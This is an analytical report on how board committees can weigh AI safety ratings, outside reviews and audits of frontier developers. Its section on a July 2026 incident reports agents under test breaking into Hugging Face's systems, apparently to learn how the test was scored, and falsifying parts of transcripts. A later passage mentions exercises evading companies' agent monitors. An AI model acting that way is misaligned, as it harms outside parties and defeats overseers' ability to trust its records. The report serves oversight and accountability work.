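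| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| Current Harms | B- | C | C |
| Safety Frameworks | B- | C+ | C |
| Existential Safety | D+ | D+ | D |
| Governance and Accountability | B | C | C- |
| Information Sharing | B+ | B- | B- |
| Average of all six letters | 2.55 | 2.10 | 1.95 |
| Average of Risk Assessment and Safety Frameworks | 2.50 | 2.30 | 2.15 |

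A C+ is worth 2.3 and a B- is worth 2.7, so Anthropic's average for the two domains is (2.3 + 2.7) / 2 = 2.50. The order of the three companies stays the same, but Anthropic's lead over OpenAI shrinks from 0.45 to 0.20. Across all six domains, Anthropic is 2.7 grade points ahead of OpenAI in total, and 2.3 of those points come from Current Harms, Governance and Information Sharing.

Even the order is less certain than it looks, because the institute appears to round its letter grades down. OpenAI's overall score of 2.28 is a C in the results table because a C+ starts at 2.3, though the report's text calls it a C+. A domain grade of C+ could therefore stand for anything from 2.3 to just under 2.7. Given such ranges, the two-domain average is between 2.50 and 2.85 for Anthropic, between 2.30 and 2.70 for OpenAI, and between 2.15 and 2.50 for Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind is still third,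 since OpenAI has the highest score in Risk Assessment and a better letter in Safety Frameworks, but OpenAI could be ahead of Anthropic.

The choice of domains changes the order lower in the ranking. When only the two domains are counted, xAI rises from seventh place to fifth, above Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, neither of which has published a framework.

The finding that no company got more than a C+ also depends on which domains count. Existential Safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, lowers every leading company's average. Without it, Anthropic's average would be at least 2.85, a B-. The institute says it included this domain even though the leading governance frameworks don't explicitly address it. Someone who thinks loss of control is the main danger would reasonably give it more weight. A director who compares the overall grades has accepted,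 probably without noticing, the institute's view of which domains matter.

### How far the raters agree

A committee would have more reason to believe a verdict on a company if different raters reached it independently. The next table compares the scores from Stelling and colleagues with the Index grades for the five companies that have both a grade and a published framework.

| Company | SaferAI framework score | Index grade for Safety Frameworks | Index overall grade |
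|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C |
| Meta | 21% | C- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C |
| xAI | 16% | D | F |

Only Meta and Google DeepMind change places between the two middle columns, and the rank correlation is 0.9, where 1 would mean identical orders. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because there are only five companies and the raters did not work independently. The Future of Life Institute takes its indicators for this domain from SaferAI and draws on SaferAI's evidence, though its own reviewers decide the grades. *Risk Governance* (2025), the Future of Life Institute's evidence for its July 2025 edition, gives Anthropic 48% on essentially the same governance criteria for which Stelling and colleagues gave it 49%.

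The raters also graded different documents. SaferAI scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, while the Index covered the later version that dropped the promise to pause unilaterally. Small differences in either rating mean little. Anthropic leads OpenAI by one percentage point in the SaferAI study, which lists the governance score for G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, as 38% in the table of results and 42% in the discussion.

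Raters who work separately disagree more. AI Lab Watch, a project of researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, scored Google DeepMind at 20% overall and Meta at 5%, whereas SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead. Stelling and colleagues explain that they counted only written commitments. Meta's framework sets out more explicit threat scenarios, while Google DeepMind's more often uses phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". Other raters give credit for published safety research, and Google DeepMind has published far more of it than Meta.

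Raters can rank the same companies in opposite orders, even under similar headings. In July 2025, Stein-Perlman (2025) gave xAI 28% and Google DeepMind 13% for sharing information about risks. That same month, the Future of Life Institute gave xAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a B for information sharing. The two headings cover somewhat different things, which may explain the reversal, but a director who saw only one of the ratings would have no reason to suspect that the other ranked the companies differently.

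Nobody appears to have published a study of how closely raters of AI companies agree. The Future of Life Institute could show how closely its own reviewers agree by releasing their individual grades anonymously. Until it does, outsiders can't tell whether a C+ means that seven reviewers broadly agreed or that some gave a B+ and others a D.

The closest evidence comes from a narrower task. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated the safety of a chatbot's responses about mental health. Only about 27% of the variation in their scores reflected real differences between the responses, and the rest came from disagreement and measurement error. Averaging helps if the disagreements are random. If a single grader has reliability r, the average of k graders has reliability

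k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = 0.27, the average score from a panel of seven would have a respectable reliability of about 0.72. But the experts' disagreements reflected different views of what a chatbot ought to do rather than random error, and they were largest on the items with the highest stakes. When graders differ in this way, the average depends on who is on the panel. Companies may be easier to tell apart than chatbot responses, so the Index could well be more reliable than these figures suggest.

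### Sustainability ratings

Investors have used ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance since the 1980s. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six leading ESG raters on the same 924 companies. The correlations between pairs of raters ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54. At that average, one rater's scores account for only about 29% of the variation in another's (0.54² ≈ 0.29). Agreement was lowest on governance, where the average correlation was 0.30.

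To find the causes, Berg and colleagues sorted the raters' 709 indicators into 64 categories and estimated how each rater combined them. They attributed the disagreement to three sources:

- **Measurement (56%).** Raters measure the same thing in different ways. One judges labour practices by how many workers leave, another by how many workers sue.
- **Scope (38%).** One rater counts lobbying, for example, and another leaves it out.
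- **Weight (6%).** Raters disagree about how much each category matters.

If AI ratings diverge for similar reasons, agreeing on weights would do little to bring them together. Raters seem to disagree about Meta mainly because SaferAI assesses only frameworks, while the others assess much more. Limiting every rating to frameworks would remove that difference in scope, but raters would still have to decide how to measure things like the independence of an outside tester.

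Berg and colleagues also found a "rater effect", in which a rater who thinks well of a company in one category tends to score it highly in the others. It explained 15% of the variation in category scores. The Index could easily have the same problem, because many of its reviewers grade several domains and already know the companies by reputation. Anthropic leads in five of the six domains, perhaps because it is better in all five, but outsiders can't check for a rater effect without the individual grades.

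Disagreement between ratings also weakens the pressure on companies, since a company that gets mixed signals doesn't know which improvements will count. Still, Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) found a real signal in noisy ESG scores, particularly in their relationship with stock returns. They opposed standardising the ratings because a single official method would lock in an imperfect measure that companies would learn to manipulate. A committee that follows this reasoning would read several ratings and look hardest at where they differ.

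### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit ratings from different agencies, by contrast, have a correlation of about 99%, according to Berg and colleagues. The agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay, which has a much clearer meaning than sustainability or safety. Yet before the 2008 financial crisis, the two largest agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's, made much the same mistake.

Both agencies gave their top grade, AAA, to huge numbers of securities built from risky home loans. In 2006 alone, Moody's gave it to $869 billion of them, more than 30 securities every working day, and 83% were later downgraded, according to HuffPost's *FCIC Testimony*. A US Senate panel concluded that the mass downgrades that began in July 2007 were perhaps "the immediate trigger for the financial crisis" (Insurance Journal, 2011). Regulators also relied on the grades. Mary Schapiro, then chair of the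 SEC, told the official inquiry that many had assumed AAA securities would stay easy to sell, and that "such reliance was mistaken", according to Brookings' *Credit Rating Agencies in the Crosshairs*.

The Senate panel's report, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, names several causes. Investors' subscriptions once funded the rating agencies, but in 1970 the agencies began charging the firms whose securities they rated, and those firms could take their business elsewhere. The law also required some banks, pension funds and insurers to hold highly rated assets, which created pressure for high ratings. The law barred the SEC from overseeing the substance of the agencies' methods.

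AI raters don't have the first of these problems, because developers neither commission nor pay for the ratings. They could come to have the second if insurers, government buyers or board committees began to require a minimum grade. A low grade is now somewhat embarrassing for a developer, but it would then cost money, giving companies a strong reason to lobby raters or promote a more lenient one. Nobody inspects the AI raters' methods either, so their ratings lack the third part of an external yardstick. The credit agencies' record also shows that agreement among raters isn't proof, because raters who share data, assumptions and incentives can all be wrong.

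### Whether a committee may rely on a rating

The case against relying on a rating can be set out in premises.

1. A committee may rely on an outsider's opinion that a risk process is adequate only if the outsider is independent of the company, has seen enough evidence, and has judged adequacy by criteria that others could apply.
2. The raters are mostly independent of the companies they rate.
3. They see little beyond what the companies choose to disclose.
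4. Their grades do not state whether a company's residual risk is acceptable.
5. So a committee may not rely on a rating as evidence that the company's risk process is adequate.

Premise 2 is the main point in the ratings' favour. Unlike a company's safety staff or its financial auditor, a rater does not depend on the company for its pay. The one clear exception is SaferAI, which helped write G42's framework. That framework then came third of 12 in SaferAI's study and got 90% for its commitment to external audits. Stelling and colleagues disclose this, and anyone can check the scores against the framework's text, but SaferAI's dual role is close to the conflict of interest that Desai fears in AI assurance.

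A rater that is independent of companies may still not be neutral. Some of the Future of Life Institute's indicators reflect its campaigning. One is whether a company has endorsed the October 2025 Superintelligence Statement, which the institute organised and which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe. Another is whether the company answered the institute's own questionnaire. The effect on the scores is small. If reviewers weighted the ten information-sharing indicators equally, each could change a company's overall score by at most about 0.07 points. But a company that lost those points could fairly say it was marked down for disagreeing with the institute's politics.

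In response to the charge of bias, the institute says that it chose reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, applied the same search rules to every company, and explained Chinese regulation to reviewers so that they would not judge Chinese companies by Western habits of disclosure. Reviewers also grade companies against absolute standards rather than against each other. None of this addresses the objection that the institute chose both the panel and the questions. Mistral made a different complaint, telling Axios that the Index penalises companies with open-weight models, whose customers can build in their own safety controls. That defence works for businesses that deploy a model responsibly, but not for users who download it to remove the controls.

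### Documents and practice

Both raters largely concede premise 3. The Future of Life Institute says it can't verify companies' claims and must assume official reports are truthful. It also can't assess some critical practices, such as how much a company spends protecting its models from theft. Its questionnaire fills some gaps, but only with the companies' own answers. Stelling and colleagues reply that a framework exists to make promises the public can hold a company to, so a vague one deserves a low score even if the company behaves better in private.

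The reply is fair to companies, but it doesn't help when a company's documents are better than its conduct. xAI's draft framework stated its risk tolerance partly in numbers. In the evidence for the July 2025 Index, the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) therefore gave xAI 71% for defining a risk tolerance, against 8% for Anthropic. That same month xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of hacking ability. The company published no report on the model's evaluations, although its framework promised to share the results. The final framework, published in August, no longer contained the thresholds.

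A safety committee is better placed than outside raters to judge its company's risk processes, because its members can look inside the company. SaferAI gave Meta, OpenAI and Nvidia 0% for internal auditor involvement because their frameworks don't mention internal auditors. A director at one of these companies can ask whether internal auditors review AI risk, and ask to see their last report.

### What a grade means without a pass mark

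Premise 4 needs some care because the Index describes an F as a failing grade. But a company that avoids an F has not shown that its risks are acceptable. The institute says that even the best performers are far from adequate, and it does not say which grade would be good enough. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) tells business customers that the scores "are not certifications" of how safely particular models perform.

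SaferAI's percentages are no easier to interpret. A company that copied the best commitment any of the 12 had made on each criterion would score 51%. A board can use that figure to see what score is possible with existing commitments, but not to decide what score is adequate. On risk analysis, which includes setting a tolerance for risk, the same company would score only 28%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that good methods for risk analysis may not exist yet. If so, a company could follow the best practice in the industry and still not know whether its risks were acceptable.

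The 2024 rubric comes closest to overcoming premise 4, since its graders would judge directly whether a framework keeps risks acceptable. But two careful graders could easily reach different answers, so a committee would be relying on their judgement rather than on criteria. That judgement might still be useful if the graders had seen the company's confidential evidence.

A committee can use a bad grade to find problems, even though a good grade doesn't prove that a framework is adequate. A low score on a criterion often means that a commitment is missing, which directors can check without trusting the rater's politics. The Index's reviewers noted that Meta's framework gives the board no power over decisions to release models. They also found it unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a release without the agreement of its executives. Boards can raise both points with management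 immediately, and they can fix the first themselves.

Comparing frameworks is useful for the same reason. When executives tell a committee that a safeguard is impractical, the committee can check whether a competitor has already promised it. For example, Nvidia commits to regular safety drills, and G42 commits to a management committee for AI risk. Companies outside the five leading developers scored highest on 24 of SaferAI's 65 criteria, although ambitious promises may be easier for companies with weaker models to make.

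### Whether grades change what companies do

The raters hope publicity will make companies improve, as has happened elsewhere. Aaron Chatterji and Michael Toffel found in 2010 that companies with poor environmental ratings later improved more than companies with better ratings or none.

The evidence that outside ratings influence AI developers is weak. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the questionnaire was "already having an impact in internal discussions" and noted that more than half of the companies now answer it. He has an obvious interest in thinking so, and participation isn't rising. Five of nine companies answered in 2026, compared with five of eight for the previous edition (Fortune (2025)), and xAI failed to reply for the first time.

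The top scores have changed little. Between July 2025 and July 2026, Anthropic's went from 2.64 to 2.66, OpenAI's from 2.10 to 2.28 and Google DeepMind's from 1.76 to 2.01, while xAI's fell from 1.23 to 0.65. The Future of Life Institute changed some indicators and reviewers over that period, so the smaller differences may not reflect real changes at the companies. In December 2025 the institute reported that companies still lacked independent oversight and measurable thresholds, and its reviewers made much the same criticisms seven months later.

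Some companies published fuller frameworks that year, probably more because of legal deadlines than because of a grade. But while Stelling and colleagues were at work, xAI and Google DeepMind each issued a new framework that lowered some of their scores. xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several promises. Google DeepMind's old framework named the internal councils that review its decisions, while the new one referred only to an "appropriate governance function". Google DeepMind also removed a figure from its definition of one danger level, AI that substantially speeds up AI research. The old definition gave twice the pace of 2020 to 2024 as an example.

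## Third-party reviews of developers by outside evaluators

Unlike raters, third-party reviewers usually have access to something the public does not, such as a model before its release, an unredacted report or the staff who wrote it. METR, a research non-profit, has done much of this work at Anthropic and OpenAI and has been unusually open about what it could not check.

### What a reviewer can examine

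The narrowest kind of outside review tests a single model. METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model for writing software, by running its own tests and reading the model's reasoning traces. It also relied on what OpenAI told it about the model's training and expected abilities. Such a review supports conclusions only about the version of the model that the evaluators tested.

A developer can also write a report arguing that some danger is low, and a reviewer can judge whether the evidence is accurate and supports the argument. This takes less work than building a separate case, and it lets the reviewer use evidence that outside tests would never produce. But the developer chooses which claims the reviewer checks. For example, a review of a report on biological weapons would not assess how well the company guards its models against theft.

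The broadest job is to audit the whole organisation. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that auditors should make this their main focus, because a true finding about one model can mislead people about the company. Suppose a reviewer confirms that the model in the invented virology example scored 52% and that its filter blocks dangerous questions. That finding would still be correct if the company had a stronger model that only its own staff used, had given one large customer a version without the filter, or had loosened the filter a week after the review. It would also be correct if a thief copied the model and ran it without the filter.

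Apollo Research, which tests models for hidden deception, makes a similar case in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before its release, and many depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Miles Brundage, one of the paper's contributors, used to work on policy at OpenAI and now runs AVERI, a non-profit that promotes AI auditing. Many of the others work for organisations that review developers or might want to, including METR, Apollo and SaferAI, so they stand to gain from demand for audits. The paper's four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) are still useful, because they require a reviewer to state how much it took on trust.

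| Level | Duration | Access | What auditors examine | How they treat possible deception | What a reader may conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, with filters on or off; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities and obvious gaps in safeguards | They mostly take the company's word | The auditors found no glaring problem in this system |
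| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the internals of key systems; decision and incident records; interviews across departments | Whether the company tests and decides as it says it does | They look for direct evidence, but assume the company isn't actively deceiving them | The company followed its process in the areas sampled |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, training data and relevant internal messages | Any system or decision, often as it happens | They expect to catch most concealment | The conclusion is very likely true, barring sophisticated deception |
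| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, computing hardware and unannounced visits, for several separate teams | All computing that bears on risk, including hidden training | They assume the company may be trying hard to cheat | The conclusion holds even against a determined cheat |

At AAL-1, auditors of the virology rule could query the model for three weeks with its filter off and report that they found no sign of dangerous help. At AAL-2, they could also rerun the company's test, confirm the 52%, check that the company had released the same model it tested, and read the record of the decision. They wouldn't expect to discover a stronger model that the company hadn't mentioned until AAL-3. An AAL-4 audit should reveal even a model that the company had worked hard to hide, and Brundage and colleagues compare this level to the verification of arms-control treaties.

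They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to become feasible by the middle of the year, and thought the two higher levels might follow in 2027 if large investments began soon. They estimated that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit about $1 million or more, and that the higher levels could cost several million dollars a year. They admit that all of these are very uncertain guesses.

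An assurance level describes how confident the auditors are in their conclusion, not how strict their standard was. Auditors at AAL-4 could be almost certain that a company had followed its virology rule even if the rule set the threshold at 95%. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine companies against the companies' own policies, the law and industry best practice, but none of these yet provides an externally set level of acceptable risk. They also want auditors to be free to define their own criteria. For now, any verdict on adequacy would therefore depend mostly on what the auditors consider good enough.

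Choosing a lower assurance level doesn't avoid this difficulty, since even limited assurance needs suitable criteria. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some other fields would not call an AAL-1 engagement an audit.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In summer 2025 Anthropic wrote a pilot report on "sabotage risk", the risk that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models would act on their own in ways that contributed significantly to a later catastrophe. It argued that this risk was very low but not negligible. Anthropic shared drafts with and without redactions, so METR could judge whether the redacted passages mattered. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed with Anthropic's assessment.

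METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, again with access to the unredacted text. Anthropic sent it a version dated 11 February and a revised one on 3 March, and METR reviewed both. Financial audits work similarly, in that management often corrects the accounts before the auditor signs. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have improved some parts. METR also promised to update its review if changes in the final public text materially affected its opinion.

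In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research and development. The next review, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, states that the reviewers did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion. They drew on additional non-public material from Anthropic and on what METR had learned in an earlier review. Their updated review already allowed for changes that METR expected Anthropic to make.

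METR criticised Anthropic's argument, but the risk may well have been as low as Anthropic said. A committee that had read the review would still know that management had not proved its case, and it could ask for better evidence without first deciding how much risk is acceptable. But METR published the review on 8 May, about three months after the date of the report, so a committee that had to decide in February would have had only management's version.

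### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two people from METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, investigated the agents' behavior. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the investigators' work in unusual detail.

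The evaluators had planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but spent six, in three visits between 29 July and 16 August, because OpenAI invited them back after they pointed out gaps in the data. On the first two visits they worked with about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and by the end they had about 1,300. They learned only on the last visit that a term they had taken for a phase of a project was the name of an agent.

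The investigators spoke with nine OpenAI researchers and could request data, but they could not take it directly from OpenAI's systems. They also could not question the main model involved, which accounted for about 95% of the agents. OpenAI had deactivated it and said its own researchers couldn't use it either.

OpenAI chose the dates that the investigation would cover, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. The questions covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the quality of its planned fixes. Greenblatt (2026) notes in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the team also did not check the claims in OpenAI's report on the incident. The investigators could therefore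 establish facts, but the agreement excluded most of what a safety committee would need to judge whether OpenAI's controls were adequate.

OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from the published text. METR secured the right to describe the scope and terms of the work, and according to a statement on the first page, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions except where noted. OpenAI allowed thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, so METR paraphrased others. METR also changed the emphasis and tone in places after hearing OpenAI's comments. It stands by its conclusions but admits that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its drafting decisions.

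The investigators concluded that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to find out how the test was scored. To check how complete their data were, the investigators picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the transcript that had produced each one. Auditors do much the same when they trace a sample of sales back to the original invoices. The investigators estimated that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages.

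The investigators were less sure of their interpretation of the transcripts, many of which were too long for three people to read. They had to give most of the analysis to AI agents, which missed data and sometimes made up findings. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, and they tended to analyze events from the attackers' point of view. METR could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled it. The attacking agents had also falsified small parts of at least 7% of the transcripts, and the investigators may have missed subtler tampering.

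METR took no payment from OpenAI but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The value of that access alone is within the range that Brundage and colleagues gave for the cost of an entire AAL-1 audit, so their estimates may be too low for work that involves this much data.

### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic's chief executive has proposed a more permanent arrangement. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators and called for developers to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reported that the evaluators would have lasting access to Anthropic's safety practices.

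Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes embedded evaluators as having access comparable to an employee's. They can observe a model during training, follow the decisions about its release and speak directly to staff. They can also report incidents and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. The announcement acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what these evaluators should see or how they should report it.

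On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive this access and would publish its risk assessments. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the team has six members and Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and with the consulting firm Accenture. By early November METR had published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report. That month, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed principles for legislation and listed steps that Anthropic had taken voluntarily.

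The right to publish is an improvement on some of METR's earlier agreements, which required it to submit evaluation reports to the company for approval. The four companies in METR's early 2026 pilot had no right to approve the resulting industry-wide report, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. However, METR cautioned that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability.

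An evaluator who works in a company's offices may come to think like the company. American regulators have long stationed examiners inside the largest banks. In 2009, after the financial crisis, the finance professor David Beim reviewed supervision at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, and staff there told him that supervisors deferred too much to the banks. METR's worry about putting companies off is a mild form of the same pressure. But Anthropic expanded METR's access five months after METR publicly found the company's argument inadequate. That is only one case, and Anthropic was under public scrutiny at the time, but it suggests that a reviewer can be critical without losing access.

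Redaction remains a problem even where the company has no veto. Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some details would help malicious actors, and others, such as those about computing power and training, are commercially sensitive. Evaluators therefore see the evidence and publish their reasoned conclusions, and readers have to trust their judgement about what is missing. A statement like the one METR negotiated with OpenAI helps because readers at least learn whether the reviewer thinks a cut was important.

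Giving evaluators the same access as employees also has limits, because companies withhold a lot of information from their own employees. Such access would not have let METR question the main model in the Hugging Face incident. Staff may also be less candid with an evaluator if they think their manager will find out what they said. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that these evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if developers give the findings little weight when making decisions. Apollo proposes that evaluators verify or falsify specific safety claims and report the results publicly. This would make a review easier to check, but a developer could still avoid a difficult question by making no claim about it.

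Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture for its work, although Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also has a commercial interest in Anthropic's success, because in December 2025 the two companies announced a partnership to sell services built on Claude.

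Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not hold shares in the company they examine or depend on it financially. Accenture, with annual revenue of about $70 billion, hardly depends on any one client, but the people in Faculty, its AI business that leads the evaluation work, might. Enron's fees in 2000 were less than 1% of Arthur Andersen's worldwide revenue, yet they mattered a great deal to the Houston partners who handled the account.

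### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how selection and payment affect auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where many polluting factories had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment at 473 factories and published the results in 2013.

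About half of the factories kept the usual system, in which each one chose and paid its own auditor. For the rest, the researchers changed several things at once. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had independent engineers later repeat the measurements at a random sample of the factories. In the second year, they also paid more to auditors whose readings were more accurate.

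The usual system was largely corrupt. Auditors reported that about 7% of readings for particulates (soot and dust) exceeded the legal limit, but back-checks showed that 59% did. A suspicious number of the reported readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading complied with the rules. The factories also cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation, and the worst polluters cut it the most.

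Because the researchers changed selection, payment and checking at the same time, they could not be sure how much each contributed. An official who copied only the central fund might get a much smaller improvement.

### What carries over to AI

Reviewers of AI developers face the same conflict of interest as the auditors in Gujarat, though for a non-profit it comes from its need for access rather than from fees. METR refuses payment from the companies it assesses, but it can't do its work unless they give it access, and a company that dislikes a review can invite someone else next time. Central payment alone would therefore not fix the conflict, because someone other than the developer would also have to choose the reviewer.

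Anthropic has accepted part of this argument. Its proposed rules for the industry would require large developers to hire an independent evaluator. The Decoder reports that the rules include a system for rating and assigning evaluators, so that developers can't pick a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues would require someone other than the developer to pay the evaluator, but only at AAL-3 and above.

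Back-checks might work even better for AI models than for factory emissions. Emissions change from day to day, so two honest engineers can get different readings. With AI, a second team can repeat the first team's tests on an exact copy of the model, provided the developer preserves a copy and lets the second team use it. OpenAI did not do this with the model it deactivated.

But the threat of rechecks is weaker when there are so few reviews. Suppose inspectors recheck one finding in five, chosen at random. An auditor who falsifies one reading at each of ten factories has an 89% chance of being caught at least once (1 − 0.8¹⁰), while a reviewer who shades one annual report on one developer has a 20% chance. To deter reviewers as effectively, inspectors would have to recheck about nine in ten reports.

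Gujarat also had a legal limit on each pollutant, and AI has no equivalent. Once the auditors reported honestly, the regulator could tell which factories were breaking the law, and it had the power to shut them down. A back-check on the virology test could confirm the model's score, but not that the threshold was right. Developers also have less to fear from an honest report, since the White House Accord attaches no penalty to a bad one. The experiment is good evidence that better incentives would make reviews of AI developers more truthful, but much weaker evidence that the developers would then become safer.

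### A small pool of reviewers

Random assignment requires a pool of reviewers, and the pool for AI is tiny. METR and Redwood investigated the most prominent AI incident of the year with three people. If each of the accord's six signatories wanted a team as large as METR's at Anthropic by the end-of-year deadline, they would need 36 evaluators, plus others to check their work.

Qualified reviewers are probably harder to find than money. In August METR reported raising about $71 million in commitments over six months, enough for about 70 AAL-2 audits at the lowest cost estimate. But reviewers have to understand how frontier models work, and most people who do can earn far more at a developer. Many reviewers have worked for a developer or might like to later. Brundage and colleagues recommend a waiting period for people who move between developers and reviewers in either direction, which makes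 sense but would shrink the pool further.

Accenture could hire evaluators faster than a non-profit can, though it will have to prove that they can do the work. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) reports doubts about both the science of evaluation and evaluators' independence, and hiring alone won't settle the doubts about the science. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* asks governments and industry to set standards for evaluators and to make sure they have funding and access.

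When a few reviewers serve every developer, a thief who broke into one of them could learn secrets about several companies at once. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models in one and probed METR's public systems in the other. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. The risk of theft gives developers a legitimate reason to limit what reviewers take away, though they could also use it as an excuse to limit it too much.

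### Whether a review can judge adequacy

METR did not need agreed criteria for much of its work. Its investigators could count the agents in an attack and trace messages to their source even if no one had set a limit on risk.

Reviewers can also show that something is inadequate. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks trying to get past some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own agents. In October it reported on a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, by one person from METR and one from Redwood. The testers found new vulnerabilities both times. If an agent can slip past a monitor, reviewers don't need a published standard to see that the monitor has a fault, although a committee would still have to decide whether the fault was bad enough to hold back a model. The finding against Anthropic's February report didn't need a published standard either,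 because ordinary standards of reasoning are enough to show that evidence doesn't support a conclusion.

A favourable verdict is harder to justify. When METR agreed that the risk of sabotage was "very low", one reader might have taken this to mean a 1 in 1,000 chance and another a 1 in 100,000 chance. Across ten such models, the first reader would expect about a 1% chance of disaster and the second about 0.01%. Two reviewers could both endorse the phrase while their estimates of the risk differed a hundredfold, and neither would have said whether the risk was acceptable.

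Professionals often judge adequacy from experience, without written criteria. Patients are right to value a surgeon's second opinion because surgeons learn how their patients fare, and over the years find out whether their own judgement is any good. No reviewer has that kind of record with AI catastrophes. A reviewer's opinion is still worth having, especially if the reviewer has seen the confidential evidence and has been willing to criticise the company before.

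A committee can get an expert opinion on adequacy from a review, but the opinion rests on the reviewer's own standard, and another competent reviewer might apply a different one. The committee can reduce this problem by having the reviewer write down the standard before starting, then deciding whether it agrees. It would then have criteria, though only for its own company.

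## Who could license the auditors and set the standards

When a company's committee and its reviewer agree on a standard, that standard does not bind other companies, and the reviewer still answers only to its client. Outsiders would have to do four separate jobs to change this.

Auditing AI companies requires someone to do four jobs. The first is to write the standards, which include criteria for what a company must do and auditing standards for how an auditor should check. The second is to license auditors, so that a firm needs permission to do the work and can lose it. The third is to inspect finished audits, because a firm that was competent when it got its licence may still do a poor job. The fourth is to make the company fix the problem or stop when an audit turns out badly.

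In US financial reporting, FASB, the PCAOB and the SEC do three of these four jobs between them. State boards license accountants, who must pass a national exam and gain supervised experience. Most of the new AI laws and proposals cover only one or two of the four jobs.

### Illinois: compulsory audits from 2028

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026. It goes further than California's and New York's earlier laws by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes of 52 to 5 in the state Senate and 110 to 0 in the House. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor start a year later.

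The audit rules in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting affiliates. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI almost certainly qualify. The auditor reports whether the company has "substantially complied" with its duties, which include following its own framework.

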